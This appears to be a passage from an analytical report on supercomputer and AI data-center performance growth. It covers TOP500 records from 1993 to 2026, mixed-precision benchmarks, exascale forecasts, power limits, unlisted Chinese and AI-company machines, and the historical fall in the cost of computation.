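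Training a language model processes many tokens together and mostly multiplies large matrices. When the model writes an answer for a single user, it produces one token at a time, which is close to multiplying a matrix by a single column. Companies serve many users at once partly to combine those columns into larger matrices.

The memory problem has been getting worse because bandwidth doubles only every 3.4 years, while FP16 speed doubles every 1.43. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 speed per unit of bandwidth has grown 32.5% a year, or about 17× in a decade. Some of the bandwidth growth was a one-time gain from high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips close to the processor. When Nvidia began using it in 2016, the bandwidth of its best data center chip more than doubled from one generation to the next. Extrapolating peak speed will greatly overestimate future speed on jobs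 limited by memory.

Shorter formats can speed up memory-limited jobs because each byte holds more numbers, but the gain depends on the bits used per number, not on the chip's peak speed. Going from 8 bits to NVFP4's 4.5 bits speeds up such a job by at most 1.8×, even on a B300, where the peak speed rises 3.1×.

### El Capitan with and without short numbers

Many supercomputers run both HPL and a mixed-precision version called HPL-MxP, so their measured speeds in different formats can be compared. HPL-MxP lets a machine solve the equations in a shorter format and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy, which HPL's rules forbid. The factorization, which is nearly all of the work, gives an approximate solution. The machine then calculates in 64 bits how far that solution is from satisfying the equations, uses the existing factors to work out a correction, and repeats until the error is small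 enough. For n equations, each correction takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for the factorization, so the corrections add little work.

El Capitan, the US machine that ranks second on HPL, leads HPL-MxP with 16.7 exaflop/s. TOP500 gives this as 9.6 times its HPL speed, based on the 1.742 exaflop/s it achieved in 2024, but its newer HPL score of 1.809 exaflop/s makes the ratio 9.2. The 2024 run took 6,306 seconds (105 minutes), according to *El Capitan*, a reference page on the machine. The HPL operation count implies a system of about 25 million equations, which El Capitan would solve in 11 minutes at its HPL-MxP rate.

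The gain is real because the answer is just as accurate. It is also larger than shorter numbers alone can explain, since even going from 64 bits to 8 would give only 8×. El Capitan's chips devote extra hardware to short formats. How much another program gains depends on whether it can correct rounding errors with equally little computation.

LineShine ranks first on HPL, but its HPL-MxP score of 7.9 exaflop/s is only 3.6 times its HPL score and puts it in fourth place. The technology site Tom's Hardware attributes the higher scores of El Capitan and the other leading US machines to hardware that LineShine lacks. CHIE-4, a SoftBank system in Japan, has the largest ratio on the list, 24.4, and ranks 21st on HPL and seventh on HPL-MxP. Part of that ratio reflects a weak HPL score, because CHIE-4 uses Nvidia's B200, which came out after Nvidia had begun cutting FP64 speed.

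## The fastest-supercomputer record, 1993 to 2026

The fastest machine on the TOP500 list ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993 and at 2.198 exaflop/s in November 2026, about 37 million times as fast. The record rose by a factor of about 570,000 in the first 20 years, but only 65 in the next 13. Shorter number formats don't inflate these figures, because the HPL benchmark requires 64-bit accuracy.

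### The record holders

The table lists eight of the machines that have held the record, with the speed and power draw of each when it first led the TOP500 list. TOP500 began listing power draw in 2008.

| Machine | First led | Speed | Increase over the row above | Power (MW) | Gigaflop per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 (US) | June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | | | |
| ASCI Red (US) | June 1997 | 1.07 teraflop/s | 18× in 4 years | | |
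| Earth Simulator (Japan) | June 2002 | 35.9 teraflop/s | 34× in 5 years | | |
| Roadrunner (US) | June 2008 | 1.03 petaflop/s | 29× in 6 years | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Tianhe-2 (China) | June 2013 | 33.9 petaflop/s | 33× in 5 years | 17.8 | 1.9 |
| Frontier (US) | June 2022 | 1.10 exaflop/s | 33× in 9 years | 21.1 | 52 |
| El Capitan (US) | November 2024 | 1.74 exaflop/s | 1.6× in 2.4 years | 29.6 | 59 |
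| LineShine (China) | June 2026 | 2.20 exaflop/s | 1.3× in 1.6 years | 42.2 | 52 |

The record took 11 years to rise from one teraflop/s to one petaflop/s, and another 14 to reach one exaflop/s. The slowdown is clearer in smaller steps. The record rose about thirtyfold three times between ASCI Red and Tianhe-2, taking five, six and five years. The next thirtyfold increase took nine years, and the record has only doubled in the four years since.

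The record rises in jumps, with long flat stretches between them. The Earth Simulator was five times as fast as ASCI White, the previous record holder, and then led for two and a half years, while Tianhe-2 led for three. Owners also upgrade or retune their machines after the first result. ASCI Red's score had more than doubled by 1999, and Frontier now runs at 1.353 exaflop/s, 23% faster than at its debut.

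LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has 45,360 processors with 304 cores each. It uses no accelerators, the separate chips for highly parallel arithmetic that perform most of the calculations in El Capitan and Frontier. LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan but draws 42% more power. TOP500 says it was installed in 2025, so it may have been the fastest machine for some months before it appeared on the list. It kept first place in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

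### How much the record slowed

The endpoints give the record's annual growth before and after Tianhe-2:

June 1993 to June 2013: (33.9 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 59.7 × 10⁹)^(1/20) = 1.94

June 2013 to November 2026: (2,198 ÷ 33.9)^(1/13.4) = 1.36

The doubling time lengthened from just over a year to 2.2 years. Ending the calculation in June 2026, when LineShine took the record, would give annual growth of 1.38× instead of 1.36×, because the record did not change over the next five months.

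The earlier rate agrees with a regression in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), a history of the list by its founders. In that fit, the speed of the No. 1 machines grew 1.89× a year from 1993 to 2014. The paper also covers winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific applications on large computers. The winners' speeds averaged about half the record HPL speed and grew 1.85× a year, so speed on scientific applications grew almost as fast as the benchmark score.

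The size of the slowdown depends on where the period is split. Tianhe-2 was nearly twice as fast as Titan, the machine it replaced, so splitting at Tianhe-2 raises the earlier growth rate and lowers the later one. Splitting at Titan, which took the record in November 2012 with 17.6 petaflop/s, gives growth of 1.91× a year before the split and 1.41× after. Splitting at Roadrunner in 2008 gives 1.92× and 1.52×. Growth slowed in every version, but a forecaster could reasonably extrapolate anything from 1.36× to 1.52× a year.

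Growth varies even more over shorter periods. In *Green HPC*, Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) calculated how much speeds rose over four-year periods, both for the No. 1 machine and for the whole list. The table shows their ratios as annual growth rates and adds the four years to November 2026.

| November to November | No. 1 machine | All 500 machines together |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 1.91× | 1.63× |
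| 2014–2018 | 1.43× | 1.46× |
| 2018–2022 | 1.66× | 1.36× |
| 2022–2026 | 1.19× | 1.42× |

The record grew faster again after 2018, then had its slowest four years of growth in the table. The combined speed of all the machines on the list changes more smoothly because it doesn't depend on when a single machine was bought. That makes it better for finding a change in trend, although a few very large machines now account for much of the total.

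### When the three series slowed

Before the slowdown, Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues called 50 years of performance growth "a very steady and continuous process" in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*. The slowest machine on the list departed from that trend first. Strohmaier and colleagues found that its speed grew 1.91× a year until 2008 and 1.55× a year afterward. They saw a similar slowdown from 2013 in the average speed of all 500 machines, which grows at the same rate as their total speed.

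They did not fit a separate slowdown to the No. 1 series. In 2019 the trade publication The Next Platform reported that the record was also flattening, but that the change was harder to see. A slowdown is hard to see in this series because a single machine can stay in first place for three years even when long-term growth has not slowed.

To find the cause, Strohmaier and colleagues counted processor sockets, each of which holds one chip, in newly listed machines without accelerators or other special processors. Speed per socket grew 1.45× a year throughout, so the slowdown came from the number of sockets per machine, whose growth fell from 1.29× a year to 1.07× in 2008. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.87× a year before 2008 and 1.55× after, close to the growth they measured for the slowest machine.

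Strohmaier's later explanation, as The Next Platform reports it, starts with the end of Dennard scaling between 2005 and 2007. Dennard scaling had let chipmakers raise clock speeds without using more power. When it ended, they added cores instead, but many programs gain less from doubling the cores than from doubling the clock speed. Companies own many of the machines at the bottom of the list and are sensitive to value for money. Some delayed buying, and others bought smaller machines than they would have before.

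These two explanations are compatible. HPL spreads its work over many cores unusually well, so HPL speed per socket could keep rising at the old rate while many customers' own programs benefited less. The recession that began in 2007 might also have cut purchases, but the slower growth continued long after it ended.

Government centers behaved differently, and Strohmaier suggested that this delayed the slowdown in the sum. Their annual budgets are fairly stable, so a center disappointed by the available machines could save for another year or two and buy a bigger one. By 2013 the centers could no longer extend the wait, partly because they also needed more memory and storage. This account fits the five-year gap between the two dates, but it is an interpretation of buyers' behavior, not a measurement.

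The series have since moved further apart. TOP500 put the slowest machine at 133.7 teraflop/s in June 2014, and ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports 2.857 petaflop/s for November 2026. That is growth of 1.28× a year, well below the 1.55× already considered a slowdown. Since June 2024, when the slowest machine ran at 2.13 petaflop/s according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, growth has been only 1.13× a year.

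The sum has grown 1.40× a year since June 2013 and 1.43× a year since June 2024. Machines near the top of the list have kept its growth from slowing. Between November 2025 and June 2026 the sum rose by 3.75 exaflop/s, and LineShine's speed equals 59% of that increase.

### A disputed growth rate

In their paper on AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues cite *Green HPC* for a much lower figure, growth of 1.45× a year in the speed of the largest TOP500 machine from 1994 to 2023. The speeds at the start and end of that period rule this out. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel led the November 1994 list at 170.4 gigaflop/s. Growth of 1.45× a year would have taken the record to about 8 petaflop/s by November 2023, but Frontier ran at 1,194 petaflop/s. The real rate over those 29 years was 1.72× a year.

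The figure comes from Benhari and colleagues, who give an "average doubling time of 1.87 years" for Rmax. Pilz and colleagues converted this correctly to annual growth, since 2^(1/1.87) is 1.45, but Benhari and colleagues don't state that it refers to the No. 1 machine. Their accompanying graph shows both the No. 1 machine and the average listed machine, and they don't give the method of averaging or the exact years in the text.

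The disputed figure of 1.87 years probably describes the average machine in recent years. The same paper's four-year ratios for 2010 to 2022 imply growth of 1.66× a year for the No. 1 machine and 1.48× for the whole list, and the disputed rate is close to the one for the whole list. It can't describe the average machine since 1994, because average speed grew much faster before 2008.

Pilz and colleagues concluded that AI supercomputers have grown faster than traditional ones, comparing 2.5× a year with 1.45×. That is true, but the gap is smaller than in that comparison. The AI record grew only 1.9× a year from 2019 to early 2025, while the TOP500 record grew 1.52× a year from Summit in November 2018 to El Capitan in November 2024. These two rates are the best comparison for those years, although the AI rate is based on peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and the TOP500 rate on measured speed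 in 64-bit.

### The exascale forecasts

In 2008, the year Roadrunner exceeded a petaflop/s, a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, examined how to build a machine a thousand times as fast. The goal was to reach an exaflop/s by 2015 using no more than 20 MW. Peter Kogge, a computer architect at the University of Notre Dame, led the study.

Meeting that date required a thousandfold increase in seven years, or growth of 2.7× a year. At the 1.91× a year that TOP500 machines had averaged until then, the increase would have taken almost 11 years, until 2019. The study expressed doubt that the technology would be ready in time, and its most aggressive design for an exaflop/s machine still needed nearly 70 MW.

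Frontier, the first exaflop/s machine on the list, arrived in June 2022. The November 2021 list had none, as The Next Platform reported at the time, although China had probably built some without submitting results. Extending the trend from Roadrunner would have given a date three years too early. A 2013 forecast from Tianhe-2 would have been worse, despite five more years of data. Growth of 1.94× a year from that machine gives an exaflop/s in mid-2018, an error of four years on a five-year forecast. Tianhe-2 was a poor starting point because it was well above the trend and growth was about to slow.

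People made the same mistake with the combined speed of all the systems on the list. In June 2013, The Register's *Top500* (2013) noted that the total had risen from 123 to 223 petaflop/s in a year and would reach an exaflop/s in about two years at that pace. The total grew only 23% the next year and did not pass an exaflop/s until June 2018.

Forecasts of power, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In 2011, Kogge and Timothy Dysart projected that an exaflop/s machine would draw up to 100 MW, according to Benhari and colleagues. Frontier drew 21.1 MW at its debut, or 19 MW per exaflop/s. It essentially met the 2008 study's power target, but seven years late.

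The projection also showed only heterogeneous machines, which combine ordinary processors with accelerators, reaching an exaflop/s. Frontier is one of these. LineShine has since passed two exaflop/s with ordinary processors alone, but the projection covered only the years up to 2024.

The 20 MW target made the forecast depend on energy efficiency. A machine that reaches an exaflop/s on 20 MW must perform 50 gigaflop per joule. At Roadrunner's efficiency, an exaflop/s would have required 2.3 gigawatts, so efficiency had to improve by a factor of 114. That improvement took 14 years, a rate of 1.4× a year. A laboratory willing to supply 60 MW and pay for three times as much hardware could have reached the same speed several years earlier.

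### Power, budgets and replacement

The table divides the record's growth since 2008, when power data begin, into changes in power use and efficiency. This helps explain why growth slowed.

| Period | Speed per year | Power per year | Efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner to Tianhe-2, 2008–2013 | 2.01× | 1.50× | 1.34× |
| Tianhe-2 to Frontier, 2013–2022 | 1.47× | 1.02× | 1.44× |
| Frontier to LineShine, 2022–2026 | 1.19× | 1.19× | 1.00× |

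The record speed grew more slowly after 2013 because the record machines' power use almost stopped growing, even though their energy efficiency improved faster than before. Rising power use accounted for 58% of the record's growth between 2008 and 2013 but only 5% between 2013 and 2022. Among the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, it accounted for about 70% of the growth in speed.

The slow growth since 2022 has a different cause, which is that the record holder's efficiency has not improved in four years. LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was at its debut but draws twice the power. El Capitan was more efficient in 2024 than LineShine is now, so better technology already existed, but LineShine did not use it.

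Each row is based on two machines, and Tianhe-2 used an unusually large amount of power for its time. But Benhari and colleagues found a similar flat period in a broader group. The average electricity use of the leading TOP500 systems was almost constant from 2014 to 2018, then doubled by 2022.

Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, describes how a power limit slows a laboratory down. Once a machine needs more electricity than the building can supply, the owner has to build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. Feldman thought that the 20–30 MW planned for the first exascale machines would limit them to a few sites. A laboratory can also pay to raise its limit, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did when it increased the power supply of its main computing building from 45 to 85 MW before installing El Capitan.

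Electricity also takes money that could buy hardware. Summit required 13 MW and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it continuously at full power would cost $11 million a year. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical life of a supercomputer as five to seven years, over which the electricity would cost $57–80 million.

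Slow growth in public budgets could also explain the flat stretch in power. Governments paid for most of the record holders, and Pilz and colleagues note that the budgets for such projects rose only slowly. If hardware costs about the same per watt, a laboratory with a fixed budget will buy a machine that draws about the same power each time, even if its building could supply more. The power data therefore can't show whether money or electricity was the limit. Feldman also saw no definitive cause for the slowdown.

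Laboratories were also keeping their machines longer. By 2017, according to Feldman, the average time a system spent on the list had tripled since 2008. Longer replacement cycles delay new records, but they can't explain slow growth that lasts indefinitely. If a laboratory sets aside the same amount every year but starts replacing its machine every six years instead of every four, it has 50% more to spend on each new machine and can buy better chips. In the long run, its best speed grows as fast as before. Lengthening cycles could have contributed to the slow growth in the years after 2013, but growth of 1.36× a year over 13 years must also have a lasting cause, such as slowly rising budgets or limited power.

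## What the TOP500 list leaves out

TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners submit a score, and the owners of the largest AI data centers don't submit one. Its record has grown slowly since 2013, for part of that period because the fastest computers were improving more slowly, and for part of it because they no longer appeared on the list.

### Who submits and who doesn't

A machine enters the list when its owner or manufacturer runs HPL on it and sends TOP500 the score. Nobody has to take part, and a score can stay on the list for years. Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system, still ranks seventh with its score from 2023.

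Some owners refuse on principle to submit their machines. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois opened Blue Waters in 2013 with a peak of about 13 petaflop/s, enough to rank near the top of the list, but never submitted it. William Kramer, who ran the project, argued that an HPL score poorly predicts speed on scientific applications and that the ranking encourages laboratories to buy the wrong machines. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) still counted the center among those boycotting the list, along with China's national laboratories.

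China's absence has affected the list much more. In late 2019 China had 227 of the 500 systems, up from 219 six months before, according to the news site CDRinfo. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives 30 for June 2026, and Xinhua gives 18 for November, against 163 for the US. Only 27 systems joined the list between those two editions, so 27 dropped off, and at least 12 of them were Chinese. China's count is falling because its older machines are dropping off the list and few new ones are replacing them, not because its computing power has shrunk to the same extent.

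TechSpot (2026) dates the absence to 2023 and attributes it to worsening relations with the US, but it began earlier for the largest Chinese machines. Press reports in 2021 said that Sunway OceanLight had reached about 1.05 exaflop/s on HPL in March of that year, 15 months before Frontier's debut, but the score never appeared on the list. In April 2021, the US government restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organizations, which gave them a reason not to disclose their hardware. In November, insideHPC (2025) reported that China was known to have several exascale-class systems.

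The Shenzhen center that owns LineShine was one of those seven organizations, so its decision to submit was a surprise. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI. Reuters reports that China returned after three years, while *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) calls LineShine the first Chinese submission in nine years. Nine years can't be right for submissions in general, since China was still adding systems in 2019, but it does fit the last time a Chinese machine led the list, in 2017.

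AI companies have little to gain from a ranking. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. The direct cost of a run is modest. The hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, or about $200,000 an hour when spread over four years, and El Capitan's HPL run took less than two hours, although preparing such a run takes much longer. But a high score in 64-bit arithmetic won't attract customers who want AI models, and competitors would learn from it how many working chips a company has in one place. Microsoft also sells computing to scientists and engineers, which may be why it submitted Eagle.

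### The November 2026 list

Only 27 systems, or 5.4% of the list, were new in November 2026. TOP500 calls this the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". A year earlier, The Next Platform counted 45 and already thought the list weak. Replacing the whole list would take five and a half years at 45 new systems every six months, and more than nine years at 27.

Total performance still rose by about 4.5% in six months. The fastest newcomer was Hangang, a South Korean government machine that entered at No. 12 with 343 petaflop/s, equal to about two-fifths of the increase.

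*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report by 翁 (2026) that cites the trade publication Network World, gives the organizers' explanation. They think growth has moved to "AI factories" (data centers for training and running AI models), and from capability systems, which use the whole machine for one very large problem, to capacity systems, which run many jobs for many users.

Sales of AI chips support the claim about AI factories. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that five US cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

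The amounts of computing power also differ greatly. The 45 machines that joined the list in November 2025 had a combined 64-bit peak of 1.48 exaflop/s, about the same as 22,000 H100s. The world's stock of AI chips was then approaching 15 million H100-equivalents. If that stock had been growing as fast as sales, more than five million of those would have been added in the previous six months. The comparison is rough because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed and many AI chips are slow in 64 bits. But no reasonable correction would close a gap of more than 200 to one.

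Low turnover began before the AI boom, however. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* traces it to 2008 and suggests that some buyers later held on to their budgets while waiting for exascale technology. In 2015 The Next Platform reported that growth was at an all-time low and the replacement rate was far below normal. TOP500 (2020) announced the smallest number of new entries since 1993, in a list whose total performance grew 9% in six months. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) found that submitters had been losing interest for years. The move to AI factories may explain why new entries fell from 45 to 27, but not the earlier decline.

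### Colossus in 64-bit arithmetic

In March 2025, El Capitan led the TOP500 list but had only 22% of the peak 16-bit speed of Colossus, as Pilz and colleagues calculated. Supercomputer owners could fairly object that the list ranks machines in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI companies rarely need. But the H100 comes from the last Nvidia generation that was very fast in that format. Nvidia's specification gives it 67 teraflop/s in FP64 with tensor cores and 34 without. The H200, which probably made up a quarter of Colossus, has the same FP64 speed. The site's peak in the list's own format was therefore:

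200,000 × 67 teraflop/s = 13.4 exaflop/s

LineShine's peak is 2.7 exaflop/s. Its processors are nearly as fast as H100s in this format. Cozma gives 60.3 teraflop/s at 690 watts for each LineShine processor, and an H100 is rated at 700 watts. Colossus was ahead mainly because it had 200,000 chips, compared with LineShine's 45,360.

The Eagle result can be used to estimate a score as well as a peak. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report on the November list, gives Eagle 561.2 petaflop/s and 2,073,600 cores. Each server has 96 ordinary processor cores and eight H100s, and TOP500 counts an H100 as 132 cores. Eagle therefore has 1,800 servers and 14,400 H100s, which reached 39 teraflop/s each on HPL. An H100 can reach only 34 teraflop/s without its tensor cores, so the run must have used them. The same calculation gives 42 teraflop/s per chip for JUPITER Booster,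 which uses Nvidia chips of the same generation.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | El Capitan | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP64 (exaflop/s) | 13.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| HPL score (exaflop/s) | about 7.8, if as fast per chip as Eagle | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Power (MW) | 300, including cooling | 30 | 42 |

Colossus would probably have fallen short of 7.8 exaflop/s, because keeping chips busy on HPL gets harder as a machine grows. At half Eagle's speed per chip, it would still have scored 3.9 exaflop/s, well above LineShine.

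It had its first 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, two months before El Capitan took the record with 1.74 exaflop/s. At only half of Eagle's speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would have scored about 1.95 exaflop/s, so El Capitan was probably never the world's fastest computer, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for newer AI chips such as the B300, which has an FP64 peak of only about 1.3 teraflop/s. A site with 650,000 B300s would have as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in November 2026, but an FP64 peak of about 0.8 exaflop/s. It would not rank among the top five machines on HPL, and the benchmark's rules don't allow it to emulate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. As AI companies replace their H100s with newer chips, fewer of their sites will be able to compete for the TOP500 record.

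The list probably omits more machines at the bottom than at the top, though they are harder to count. The slowest listed machine runs at 2.857 petaflop/s, which about 73 H100s could match at Eagle's speed per chip. Those chips would fit in ten servers and cost about $2 million. Millions of them are in use, so thousands of unlisted clusters could probably qualify. The speed of the 500th machine now depends on who submits results and is very weak evidence of how fast the world's 500th fastest computer is.

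### Counting chips from satellite images and permits

Since the owners don't report their machines, researchers have to look for them. Pilz and colleagues based their coverage estimate of 10–20% on public figures for chip production and sales. Their dataset covers about 10% of the total performance of all AI chips produced until 2025 and about 15% of the performance owned by the largest companies. Coverage is better for the systems that mattered most to AI development, and the dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Google's systems are a particular gap because the company keeps most of its chips for itself and seldom says where they are.

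Epoch AI compiles its newer database by looking for buildings. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimates held 44% of global AI computing power. The researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news and social media, then study satellite images and building permits. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so they can estimate how much IT power a site can support from its visible cooling equipment. When they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the chip count by the server power per chip. This method is more reliable, but they can use it less often.

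Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, the leader by IT power in November 2026, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. Its estimated lead over Colossus 2 is only 10%, so their order is quite uncertain. Including cooling could also change the order. To estimate total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence for a site. With those defaults, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2 about 1,320 MW.

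The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 or will stay below about 100 MW, though its threshold is lower outside the US. These gaps affect the world total much more than the record, because a gigawatt data center is easy to spot in satellite images. Identifying the chips inside it is more difficult.

A site isn't necessarily one computer, which is a bigger problem for comparisons with TOP500. Its owner can divide it among several customers or run many jobs in parallel, and chips in different buildings may never work on the same calculation. An HPL score shows that all of a machine's parts can work together on a single problem. New Carlisle's IT power is about 25 times LineShine's power draw, but nobody outside the companies involved knows how much of the site can work as one machine.

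### Records for AI data centers

The record for computing capacity at a single AI site has changed hands often since August 2024. The table shows Epoch AI's capacity estimates and when each site reached that capacity.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
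| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

Epoch AI's trend line through these records doubles every seven months. Epoch AI published the trend in June 2026, so later sites offer a small test. Extended to mid-November 2026, the line reaches about 1.35 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.5 million or so that Colossus 2 had. However, Epoch AI already knew in June that Colossus 2 was under construction.

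The record for IT power has grown 2.3× a year since mid-2024. Computing capacity has grown faster, which implies that computing per watt has grown about 1.43× a year, although that figure depends largely on the chip efficiencies Epoch AI assumed.

The power record rose about sixfold between mid-2024 and September 2026. Errors of the size that Epoch AI expects could not account for all of that growth. If the first estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4 and the last too high by the same factor, power would still have grown 1.7× a year. By comparison, the power draw of the TOP500 record holder grew 1.19× a year from Frontier to LineShine.

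Sites under construction suggest slower growth. The largest capacity that Epoch AI projected for the beginning of 2028 is 3.7 million H100-equivalents, at Meta Hyperion, while the seven-month trend would reach about 5.3 million. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, while growth of 2.3× a year from New Carlisle's current level would reach about 3,600 MW by then. These shortfalls are weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies have built some of the largest sites in under two years, so construction of the largest site of 2028 may not have started yet.

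### What the list does better

TOP500 scores come from timed runs and can fall well short of advertised speeds. Eagle's H100s reached 58% of their FP64 peak, and outsiders can't calculate this ratio for Colossus 2. TOP500 also lists the power drawn by many machines, so readers can check energy efficiency without relying on specification sheets.

The list also covers a far longer period than any alternative. It began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, according to IT-Online, and has now used the same benchmark for 33 years. Pilz and colleagues' regressions begin in 2019, and Epoch AI's site records begin in 2024. Forecasters have no other comparable record of large machines for studying how computing growth behaves over decades, including how it slows.

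The TOP500 list covers public science well, except in China. It includes all the operational supercomputers of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint program, and the three American exascale machines. Publicly funded centers have good reason to submit their machines because they want to show what they bought. TOP500 remains the best source on the computing power available to academic and government scientists.

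### How much of the slowdown is real

The slowdown before 2019 was mostly real. It began at the bottom of the list in 2008 and reached the top around 2013, when AI companies had no machines fast enough to challenge the record. As late as January 2019, the fastest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues could identify was Summit, which also led the TOP500. Adding Blue Waters to the list wouldn't change the record, since Titan was faster.

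Counting China's undeclared machines modestly reduces the slowdown in record speed. The listed record grew by a factor of 1.94 a year up to Tianhe-2 in 2013, then by 1.47 a year up to Frontier in 2022. If the second period ends instead with OceanLight's reported score from March 2021, its rate rises to 1.56, which removes about a fifth of the slowdown on a logarithmic scale.

AI sites change the later years much more. From Tianhe-2 to November 2026, the listed record grew 1.36× a year. If Colossus had scored 7.8 exaflop/s and nothing had beaten it since, the rate would be 1.50×. A newer site with many of Nvidia's B200 chips, which still have substantial 64-bit speed, might score higher, but a score three times that of Colossus would raise the rate only to 1.63×. Measured by 64-bit speed, missing machines therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the slowdown since 2013.

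The Next Platform estimated a smaller shortfall. It judged from the list's trend that the top machine of November 2025 should have had a peak of about 8 exaflop/s, instead of El Capitan's 2.8. By this estimate, AI sites had made up the whole difference, since Colossus had passed 8 exaflop/s months before. But the estimate must be based on a much slower trend than that of the list's first 20 years. Growth of 1.94× a year from Tianhe-2 would have taken the record past 100 exaflop/s by late 2025, and no known site comes close to that in 64-bit arithmetic.

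The largest machines have kept getting faster quickly in low-precision number formats. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which at the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 1,500 exaflop/s, more than seven times the peak of Colossus in March 2025. The listed record rose only 26% over the same period. The list misses this growth partly because the owners don't submit results and partly because HPL would hardly reflect it even if they did.

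The AI boom could also be slowing the list by leaving laboratories with slower machines, which better coverage wouldn't fix. Laboratories buy chips from the same manufacturers as AI companies, and 翁 expects competition for hardware to intensify. If AI companies outbid a laboratory, or a manufacturer cuts FP64 speed to suit them, the laboratory gets a slower machine. Government money can offset some of this. The Next Platform reports that the US Department of Energy is funding nine new machines at three national laboratories, but describes future funding for other scientific computing centers as unclear.

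## Computing per dollar

The amount of computation a dollar buys has a much longer record than the speed of the largest machine, because it can be calculated even for a clerk adding by hand, from the clerk's speed and wage. The record shows that computing per dollar barely improved before the 1940s, rose very fast until 2006 and rose more slowly after that. The average AI chip sold in 2025 was much better value than the average one sold in 2023. Rental prices rose sharply in 2026, and for most of the year a dollar probably rented less computing than in late 2025.

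### From clerks to personal computers

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles speeds and costs for 253 computing devices, from manual arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus, a Yale economist, defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiplies them in 80 seconds.

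No single test suits all these devices, so he linked several together. For the period up to the Second World War, he mainly measured the time an addition takes, because commercial machines did little else. For computers up to about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory, word length and the time for input and output. For later computers, he used benchmark programs, whose tasks range from word processing to particle physics.

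Errors can build up in a chain like this, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. That made it 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times according to the chained index.

His costs are for the use of a machine, not its purchase. He assumed a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, then added operating costs. For an H100 at $26,000, the capital part of this formula gives:

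$26,000 × (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2,000 hours = $2.60 per hour

The assumption of 2,000 hours of use a year suits an office machine. A chip that runs day and night would cost $0.59 an hour if the other assumptions stayed the same, although AI chips probably lose value much faster than 10% a year.

Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion after inflation. Almost all of that decline came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and some performed worse than an abacus. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120.

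The table converts the rates from Nordhaus's regression, which are logarithmic, into annual growth factors.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01× (not clearly above zero growth) | |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57× | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53× | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44× | 1.9 years |
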